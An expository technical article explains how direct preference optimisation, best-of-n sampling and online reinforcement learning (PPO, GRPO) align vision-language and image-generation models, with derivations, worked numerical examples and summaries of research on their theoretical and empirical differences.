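# Direct preference optimisation, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning for aligning multimodal models

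## The three methods and the models they are applied to

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, here mostly text with images or video. Developers train such a model on large collections of captioned images and then on examples of good answers. The trained model still makes mistakes, such as describing things that are not in a picture or drawing something other than what the user asked for. Alignment here means the further step of bringing its outputs closer to what people judge correct and useful. Most alignment work uses three methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws several outputs for each request and returns the one with the highest score from a separate scoring model. Online reinforcement learning trains the model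 by trial and error, using scores for the outputs it generates during training.

The models fall into two families. Those in the first take in images and write text. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The characteristic failure is hallucination, a statement about an image that the image does not support. For example, a model shown a bicycle whose front wheel has been erased may answer that the wheel is there. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that vision-language models often describe a removed essential part as visible. According to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), early research on hallucination looked mainly at objects that appear in the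 caption but not in the picture, and later work added wrong attributes and wrong relations between objects. Objects seem to be the largest group. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about 1,400 model answers that people had corrected by hand, 41.2 per cent of the hallucinations concerned objects, 20.3 per cent positions, 16.5 per cent numbers and 10 per cent attributes.

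One explanation for these errors is that the language model was trained on text before it was trained to use images, and so learned strong associations between things that usually occur together. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) describes a tendency to rely on those associations, or on the wording of the question, more than on the image.

Models in the second family take in text and make images or video. Some predict a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model predicts words. Diffusion and flow models start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. The failure in this family is output that doesn't match the request, even when it is well drawn. For example, a model asked for a red cube to the left of a blue sphere may draw a blue cube and a red sphere.

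In both families, $x$ is the input (a question and a photograph, or a text prompt) and $y$ is the output (an answer, or a picture). The policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for a given input, and $\theta$ is its weights. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. For a model that works in tokens, the log-probability of an output is easy to compute because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Diffusion models have no such simple sum, so DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm described below) must be modified for them.

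### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. DPO uses these pairs as training data. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning depend on reward models, which are usually trained on such pairs too.

Researchers obtain the pairs in two ways, as Amirloo and colleagues show in their comparison of published datasets. In some datasets, a judge ranks existing model outputs. For LLaVA-RLHF, crowdworkers compared two answers from the model LLaVA and picked the one that fitted the image better, which gave 10,000 pairs. VLFeedback has 80,000 examples, with answers from twelve models and grades from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. In other datasets, an annotator or a model edits one answer to make the other. For RLHF-V, annotators corrected mistakes in model answers, so the corrected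 text became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. For POVID, the chosen answers were 17,000 existing reference answers, and GPT-4V inserted errors into them to produce the rejected ones.

Amirloo and colleagues add a method that needs neither annotators nor a second model. They block part of the policy's access to the image while it writes, so that its answer reflects what the language model would guess from incomplete visual information. They use that answer as the rejected one. They then compare the two answers with a sentence-similarity model to make sure they differ in content, not just wording.

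The two responses in a ranked pair may differ in length, tone and detail as well as accuracy, and the label does not show which difference decided the ranking. A built pair isolates the error much better, but the policy might never have made that error by itself.

A reward model learns from such pairs to give any single output a score that stands in for human judgement. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

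$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_c$ the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point for the chosen output gives 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

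The loss is 0.69 when the reward model gives both responses the same score, 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning. We can use it to compare an answer with others to the same question, but it may be of little use for comparing answers to different questions.

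*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) fully describes a multimodal example. The team took a model that already answered questions about images and video, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it with the loss above while keeping the vision encoder fixed. For much of their new data, the chosen answer was an existing reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own answer, which GPT-4o had judged worse than the reference. They also removed pairs whose chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, because a reward model trained on those can learn to favour long answers. The reward model's average scores differed between kinds of task, as expected from the argument about constants.

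This is an outcome reward model, which scores a finished output. A process reward model scores each step leading to it, so it suits written-out reasoning. When a question has a checkable answer, such as a number read off a chart, a short program that compares the model's answer with the correct one can replace the reward model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on preference pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities, measured against those of the reference model, take the place of the score $r$ in the Bradley-Terry loss; a short derivation from the objective of reinforcement learning justifies the swap. Write $s(y)$ for the log-probability ratio of an output, which measures how far training has moved its probability away from the starting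 value:

$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The constant $\beta$, which the developer sets, governs how closely the policy stays to the reference model.

Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so both log-probability ratios for a pair of answers are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability ratio to 2 for the chosen answer and lowers it to −3 for the rejected one, the policy is about seven times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin (the quantity to which $\sigma$ applies) is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since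 $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss falls to about 0.47.

A pair influences training less as the policy learns to order it correctly. Each pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma$ of its negative margin. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.38 for the pair in the example above. A pair with a margin of −0.5, which the policy orders incorrectly, has a weight of 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues report that a language model can degenerate when trained without this weighting.

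A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy nearer to its starting point. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the same ratios, the margin would be 2.5 and the loss only 0.08, so training would do little to move the policy further.

The formula also allows the loss to fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training. Ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5, and hence the same loss, as ratios of +2 and −3. Lambert says that in practice both probabilities commonly fall, and the rejected one falls further. The lost probability must move to other outputs, possibly ones that appear in no pair. He suggests this may be one reason why methods that train on fresh outputs can do better, but says its exact impact is not well known.

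To apply DPO, the developer samples two outputs from the starting model for each input, has a judge mark the better one, and minimises the DPO loss over the stored pairs. Many developers instead reuse a public dataset whose outputs came from other models. When the model that produced the outputs is not available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the starting model on the preferred outputs, so that the reference model more closely resembles the one that produced them.

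This is an offline method, in which all the training data exist before training begins, whereas an online method samples from the policy during training. Amirloo and colleagues make the same distinction and point out that it depends on more than what produced the pairs. Even if the policy generated every pair, it changes as it trains, so the stored outputs gradually stop resembling what it would generate now.

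DPO can also be run online. The current policy generates two or more new outputs, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and the usual DPO loss is applied to that pair. Iterative DPO does this in rounds, with a new batch of pairs each time. Amirloo and colleagues also tried a mixture in which each training example was equally likely to be a stored pair or a new one.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling takes place when someone uses the model. It has three steps:

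1. Sample $n$ outputs from the model for the same input, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Score every output with the reward model.
3. Return the output with the highest score and discard the others.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. If a model writes four descriptions of a photograph and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the user sees the fourth. The model keeps the same tendency to hallucinate and has to generate four descriptions again for the next request.

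Best-of-n sampling depends on the quality of both the samples and the reward model. If all four descriptions mention a wheel that is not there, selection cannot remove it. If one of the four is accurate but the reward model gives a more fluent one a higher score, the user gets the more fluent one. However, the method works even when the developer cannot change the model's weights, as long as the model can supply several outputs. The developer can also swap the reward model or change the number of samples without retraining anything.

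Some papers call the procedure above "rejection sampling". Lambert keeps that name for a training method in which the developer samples and scores outputs in the same way, then fine-tunes the model on the selected ones. In the sections that follow, best-of-n always means selecting an output when the model is used.

### Online reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats the model as an agent that acts and receives rewards. For a model that writes text, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, spell out the correspondence: the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. The aim of training is to maximise

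$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own outputs. The second subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's.

The penalty is used because the reward model learned from a limited set of outputs and is reliable only near them, so a policy that moves far from them can produce bad outputs that score well. Past a certain point, called over-optimisation, a higher reward-model score goes with lower true quality. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy may settle on a single high-scoring answer. Best-of-n has no explicit penalty of this kind, but all its candidates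 come from the unaltered model.

Since the outputs consist of discrete tokens, a developer cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the weights. The algorithm has to try outputs and see how they score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robot simulations and Atari games among other tasks, became the standard choice for language models. In outline, one round goes as follows:

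1. The current policy writes an output for each input in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished output, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A second network, the value model or critic, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is the amount by which the outcome beat that estimate.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, lowers that of tokens with a negative one, and corrects the value model. Then a new round begins with fresh outputs.

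PPO takes several small steps on each batch before sampling again, and the danger is that the policy runs too far on the strength of a few lucky outputs. A clipping rule limits this. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

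If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20 per cent more likely, because the expression is flat beyond that point. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once it has become 20 per cent less likely. There is no such limit in the opposite direction, so the algorithm can always undo a move that went the wrong way.

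The value model is the expensive part. It is typically about as large as the policy, and the developer has to train it at the same time. It is also hard to train well, since the reward model usually delivers one score at the very end of an output while the value model must make a prediction at every token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in text, does away with it. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same input, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

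$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The four descriptions from before, treated as a group, have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every token receives the advantage of its description, so the tokens of the first description become less likely and those of the fourth become more likely. These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared deviations by the group size. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which gives advantages of about −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor, the group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.

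GRPO otherwise closely follows PPO. It keeps the clipping rule but places the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. In the original experiments, the policy generated 64 outputs per question and was updated once before sampling again, so $\rho$ equalled 1 and clipping had no effect.

Comparison within a group suits a reward model trained on pairs, because such a model is informative about differences between outputs for the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same four advantages as the rewards above, so GRPO can amplify a difference that may be only noise in the reward model. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division, which would make the advantages in the worked example −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. However, this weakens the push from hard questions on which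 only one or two outputs succeed. If all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero under either version and the group adds nothing to the reward signal.

GRPO is one of several algorithms that do not use a value model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also lists RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++.

### Where the reward model comes in

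In much of the published work, a reward model, or another AI model acting as one, picked the DPO pairs, so the common contrast between DPO and a reward model is false there. Of the four descriptions, best-of-n returns the one with a score of 0.8. GRPO trains on all four, weighted by their advantages. For DPO, a developer can mark the 0.8 description as chosen and the 0.2 description as rejected, so the scorer shapes the policy in this case too.

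Yu and colleagues describe several multimodal systems that use a model's judgements to prepare preference data for DPO. CLIP-DPO labels its data with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. RLAIF-V splits each answer into sentences, turns each sentence into a question and puts the questions to an open model. It adds up the results into a trustworthiness score, which determines which answers form the pairs. LLaVA-Critic trains its own scoring model and then applies DPO in repeated rounds. VLFeedback, which uses grades from GPT-4V, also belongs to this group. Lambert finds that most of the popular DPO datasets for text-only models now also consist of outputs rated by a strong model.

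LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V are exceptions because their judgements came directly from crowdworkers and annotators, respectively. Pairs made by deliberately inserting errors are also exceptions because they need no ranking.

Zang and colleagues used their reward model to train a policy with PPO, then used the same model for best-of-n sampling from the trained policy, which improved results further. They argue that it could also select DPO pairs at low cost. They attribute the popularity of DPO in multimodal research partly to the lack of good open reward models, which left researchers to pay for human labels or a proprietary judge.

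The methods therefore differ mainly in when outputs are scored and which model produces them. Offline DPO uses outputs scored once, before training, which may come from other models. Reinforcement learning and online DPO score the policy's current outputs throughout training, and best-of-n scores outputs at every request. If an experiment gives reinforcement learning a strong reward model but trains DPO on pairs labelled by a weak judge, the result reflects the difference in scorers as much as the difference in algorithms.

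| Method | Learns from | Reward model in training | Reward model in use | Fresh samples in training | Extra cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (offline) | Stored pairs | Not in the loss; often picks the pairs beforehand | No | No | None |
| Online DPO | Pairs of new outputs | Yes, or another judge | No | Yes | None |
| Best-of-n | Nothing; selects by score | No policy training | Yes | No | n − 1 more outputs, n scorings |
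| PPO | Scores | Yes, plus a value model | No | Yes | None |
| GRPO | Scores compared within a group | Yes, or a program that checks answers | No | Yes, several per input | None |

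## What the mathematics predicts

DPO and online reinforcement learning share an objective that has an exact solution, so under ideal conditions they should produce the same policy. Best-of-n sampling solves a closely related problem without training. The algebra applies to images as well as text because it uses only an output's probability and reward. However, the experiments described below all used text-only models.

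### The optimum that DPO and reinforcement learning share

For a single input $x$, writing out the KL divergence puts the whole objective under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\Big[\, r(x,y) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Now take the reference model's probability for each output, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one:

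$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this new distribution:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Substituting that expression for $r$ in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

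$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the one policy that maximises the objective.

Suppose the reference model writes four descriptions, each a quarter of the time, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes the best one 33 per cent of the time and the worst one 18 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the best one 86.5 per cent of the time and the worst one 0.2 per cent. A description that the reference model never writes still has a probability of zero under the optimal policy, however high its reward.

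Reinforcement learning approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error. DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues derived it, uses the same relation in the other direction:

1. The equation for $r(x,y)$ above gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy. It isn't usable as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every output the model could produce.
2. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the $\beta \log Z(x)$ that they share cancels.
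3. The probability that people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$ is therefore $\sigma$ of $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-probability ratios under $\pi^*$.
4. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts the weights until the formula fits the recorded choices. The negative logarithm of that probability is the DPO loss.

The algebra holds for the four descriptions. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability ratio is 1.24 for the best description and −4.76 for the worst. Multiplying the difference, 6, by $\beta$ gives 0.6, the difference between their rewards. Someone whose choices follow these rewards would prefer the best description to the worst only 65 per cent of the time, but because $\beta$ is small, the optimal policy writes it about 400 times as often.

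The substitution does not restrict which preferences DPO can learn. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can take this form, up to a term that depends only on the input, and such a term changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

### When the two methods should agree

Both methods should reach $\pi^*$ if three conditions hold:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators differ from one another. A failure here hurts DPO and the usual kind of reward model alike.
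- The policy can represent the optimum, and the reward model can represent the true reward.
- The preference pairs cover the outputs that matter.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the equivalence. Fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same solutions as DPO if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

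Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when one of the two models is too limited. They assumed unlimited data and exact optimisation to isolate the effect of the models' limits. They scored each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
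| Policy can represent the optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Reinforcement learning is at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy model is too limited, reinforcement learning still has an accurate reward and finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO instead fits the recorded choices as closely as it can, so it can end up with a worse policy, and online DPO does not always close the gap. When only the reward model is too limited, reinforcement learning optimises the wrong target, while DPO avoids this problem because it does not use a reward model. If both models are limited in exactly the same way, reinforcement learning and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

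Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and used a separate harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO with the weak policy and lost to it with the weak reward model. The models are tiny by current standards, but the result suggests a possible reason why earlier studies disagreed. Shi and colleagues note that DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, where the reward model was relatively weak, while later work on larger models found PPO ahead when it had a good reward model.

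DPO may also be at a disadvantage when data are limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ pairs, a reward model that makes use of this sparsity has a squared error that falls roughly as $k \log d / n$. DPO's error falls only as $d/n$, because the policy's token probabilities depend on the reference model as well as on the simple reward. The paper cites a measured $k/d$ of 4.2 to 7.5 per cent for one reward model. With 4,096 features and 5 per cent of them relevant, $k \log d$ is about 1,700, so the reward model's advantage would be a factor of two or three, leaving constants aside. This assumes an idealised estimator, and the guarantee for the version that is practical to compute is weaker. In a test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the reward model judged better than the DPO policy, especially when there were few pairs.

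### Coverage

The last of the three conditions needs a definition. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, say that the data have global coverage if, for every possible policy $\pi$ and every output,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for some constant $C$. Here the stored outputs come from the reference model, so the condition holds if that model gives every possible output a probability of at least $1/C$. For a model that writes paragraphs or draws pictures, $C$ would have to be astronomically large. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of reaching the optimum, while local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning.

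Suppose a model can give three answers to a question about a photograph. The reference model gives A and B 49.95 per cent of the time each and C 0.1 per cent. The stored pairs compare only A with B. One trained policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 66.6, 33.3 and 0.1 per cent. Another gives them 2, 1 and 97 per cent. A is twice as likely as B in both, so the DPO loss is identical, but their KL divergences from the reference model are about 0.06 and 6.6 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Online reinforcement learning samples from the policy, so under the second policy it would draw C often and subtract a large penalty from the reward each time. It would favour C only if the reward model gave C a score high enough to outweigh that penalty. If the reference model never gave C, the second policy's divergence would be infinite, and Song and colleagues proved that DPO can produce such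 a policy.

This also bears on DPO's tendency to make both the chosen and the rejected answer less likely. Song and colleagues argue that this fall can be useful. If the stored pairs contain only mediocre answers and the network generalises well, the lost probability can move to better answers that appear in no pair, but it can go to worse ones if the network generalises badly.

They also tried a partial remedy, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and computes the KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples. In summarising Reddit posts, HyPO achieved a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and stayed closer to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap between online and offline training, but note that adding such a penalty to DPO does not fully close it.

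### The distribution that best-of-n samples from

Best-of-n involves no training and no $\beta$, yet its output distribution also has an exact form. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw from the model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that when no two outputs have the same score,

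$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The first term is the probability that all $n$ draws score at or below $y$, and the second is the probability that all score below it. The difference is the probability that $y$ is the best of the batch. For the four equally likely descriptions and $n = 4$, best-of-$n$ sampling selects the best one 68 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.75^4$) and the worst 0.4 per cent of the time. Only the order of the scores matters. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would give the same percentages but would greatly change the optimum of the reward-minus-KL objective.

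When scores are continuous, so that ties practically never happen, best-of-n beats a single draw with probability $n/(n+1)$. Best-of-n chooses from $n$ outputs, and the single draw brings the total to $n + 1$. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the single draw wins with probability $1/(n+1)$.

The KL divergence takes one more step. For a single draw, $u = F(y)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

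$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $n = 16$, best-of-n beats a single draw 94.1 per cent of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. With $n = 64$, the figures are 98.5 per cent and 3.17 nats, so four times the computation raises the win rate by 4.4 percentage points. A win here means a higher score from the reward model used for selection, so people may see a much smaller improvement.

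Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, often quoted as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL divergence of best-of-n from this model cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ rises. The win rate also cannot exceed 75 per cent, because half of the opponent's draws are the same good output and count as ties. A yes-or-no question about a picture resembles this case, while a long description is closer to the continuous case. Published curves that rely on the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n moves from the reference model.

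The density also shows how close best-of-n is to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by $n F(y)^{n-1}$. The resulting distribution is exactly the optimum of the reward-minus-KL objective if the reward is $\log F(y)$ and $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. In the worked examples of Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n came close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence, though its distribution over outputs could differ considerably from the optimal policy's.

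### Outputs the model almost never produces

Suppose a model answers a question about a chart correctly 20 per cent of the time. A perfect selector picks the right answer whenever it is among the samples, so best-of-n succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^n$.

Now suppose that 4 per cent of the model's answers are wrong but so plausible that the selector scores them above the right answer, and that it scores the other wrong answers, 76 per cent of the total, below it. The selector then picks the right answer only if the batch contains at least one copy of it and none of the plausible wrong answers. The probability of this is $0.96^n - 0.76^n$.

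| Samples (n) | Perfect selector | Selector misled by 4% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 61.0% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 50.8% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 7.3% |

The perfect selector keeps improving as $n$ grows, but the imperfect one improves only up to $n = 8$. Beyond that, extra samples mostly add chances to draw a deceptive answer, which is a simple form of over-optimisation. A selector that scores at random stays at 20 per cent for every $n$.

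A good selector helps little when the model rarely produces the right answer. If the model produces it once in a thousand tries, a perfect selector finds it in 1.6 per cent of batches of 16 and 6.2 per cent of batches of 64. Beirami and colleagues give an example in which the best output has a probability of 0.0001, and best-of-n hardly changes until $n$ approaches 10,000.

In principle, reinforcement learning can do more with such an output. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for all others and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises the answer's probability from 0.01 per cent to 69 per cent. But the algorithm has to sample the answer before it can reward it, and a group of 64 samples contains it only 0.6 per cent of the time. Unlike selection, training on easier inputs may make the right answer to a hard one more likely.

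### Why fixed pairs fall behind

If DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum, training on stored outputs should work about as well as training on fresh ones. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this with T5 language models on four text datasets: summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled all the stored pairs. Offline training used those labels directly, while online training used them to fit a smaller, 770-million-parameter preference model, which then judged fresh outputs from the policy. Both used the same loss, IPO, which is related to DPO but uses a squared error. The team compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model rather than at equal compute.

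Online training won on all four datasets, both at a given KL divergence and at its peak, although its labels were second-hand and the team had tuned the offline runs more thoroughly. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order and trained offline on the result. This gave little improvement except on the chatbot data, so access to the same outputs did not explain the gap. Light shuffling did no harm, while heavy shuffling did.
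- They trained offline on outputs from the finished online policy, which were much better than the original ones. The offline policy barely improved on its starting point. Data helped most when at least one output in each pair came from the starting model.
- They used each policy as a judge of stored pairs. Offline policies picked the better output 60 to 70 per cent of the time and online policies slightly less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better answers.
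- They enlarged the policy to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters. The gap narrowed only slowly.

These results fit the idea that stored pairs become less useful as the policy changes, because the policy learns most from a pair when it could plausibly have generated both outputs. The models and datasets are now old, and the team did not test images, so the study is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect today.

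In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved the idea for a simplified class of policies. If each batch of new pairs is large enough, each round of DPO brings the policy nearer to the optimum, so its samples cover the optimum better and the next batch is more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, online DPO needs a number of pairs proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while in the worst case any method limited to samples from the starting model needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, those factors are 4.6 and 10,000. Kim and colleagues also describe another way to reach this speed, which selects informative pairs using a partly pre-planned procedure and needs only two rounds.

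The theorem assumes that every round brings new labels that follow people's true preferences. Tang and colleagues had no such labels, because their online judge was trained only on the stored pairs. The theorem therefore applies most directly to a developer who keeps collecting new labels from annotators, and it cannot by itself explain why online training did better in their experiments.

### Judging may be easier than generating

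Swamy and colleagues start from that puzzle. A reward model trained on stored pairs contains no information that the pairs lack, and sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer. In theory, training a reward model first can only lose information.

To check that the advantage was real, they removed as many differences between online and offline training as they could. The task was again to summarise Reddit posts, with models from the Pythia family. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same pairs. Both arms used the DPO loss. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top and bottom ones. GPT-4o, used as the judge, still preferred the results of online DPO. Online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human data.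 Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training added almost nothing, which counts against the view that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier.

Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A reward model has to score only the finished text. A policy has to choose each token in view of everything that might follow it, which is a harder function to learn from the same pairs. Training therefore finds a fairly simple reward model first, and the online stage searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models. Three results support this:

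- A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries in best-of-n almost as well as one of equal size.
- When the summaries were only two words long, so that writing was hardly more difficult than judging, online training gained at most about one percentage point.
- When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a stored reference summary, online training gained nothing. To judge by that standard, a model has to know the reference text, and a model that knows the text can simply write it.

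Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals. The shuffled-data test is a problem for it, because those pairs were already labelled by a separate preference model. An offline learner therefore had the benefit of the easier judging task, but it still fell short on most datasets. Staleness and the ease of judging probably both contribute.

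If the argument is right, online training should help multimodal models more with long image descriptions than with one-word answers. The argument also depends on the reward model being able to check the output against the image. If the reward model has the same visual weaknesses as the policy, recognising an error may be no easier than avoiding it.

### Training a model towards best-of-n

Distillation moves the extra computation of best-of-n sampling from use to training. The developer trains the policy to imitate the distribution $\pi^{(n)}$, so that a single draw is about as good as the best of $n$. The formula $n F(y)^{n-1}$ gives the target, and $F(y)$ is easy to estimate by counting how many sampled outputs score below $y$. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions from 2024. One minimises a symmetric divergence between the policy and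 $\pi^{(n)}$, another estimates $F$ and updates the policy to match, and others build preference pairs from the best and worst samples. The distilled model doesn't need a reward model in use, but it inherits any mistakes the reward model made in ranking the samples.

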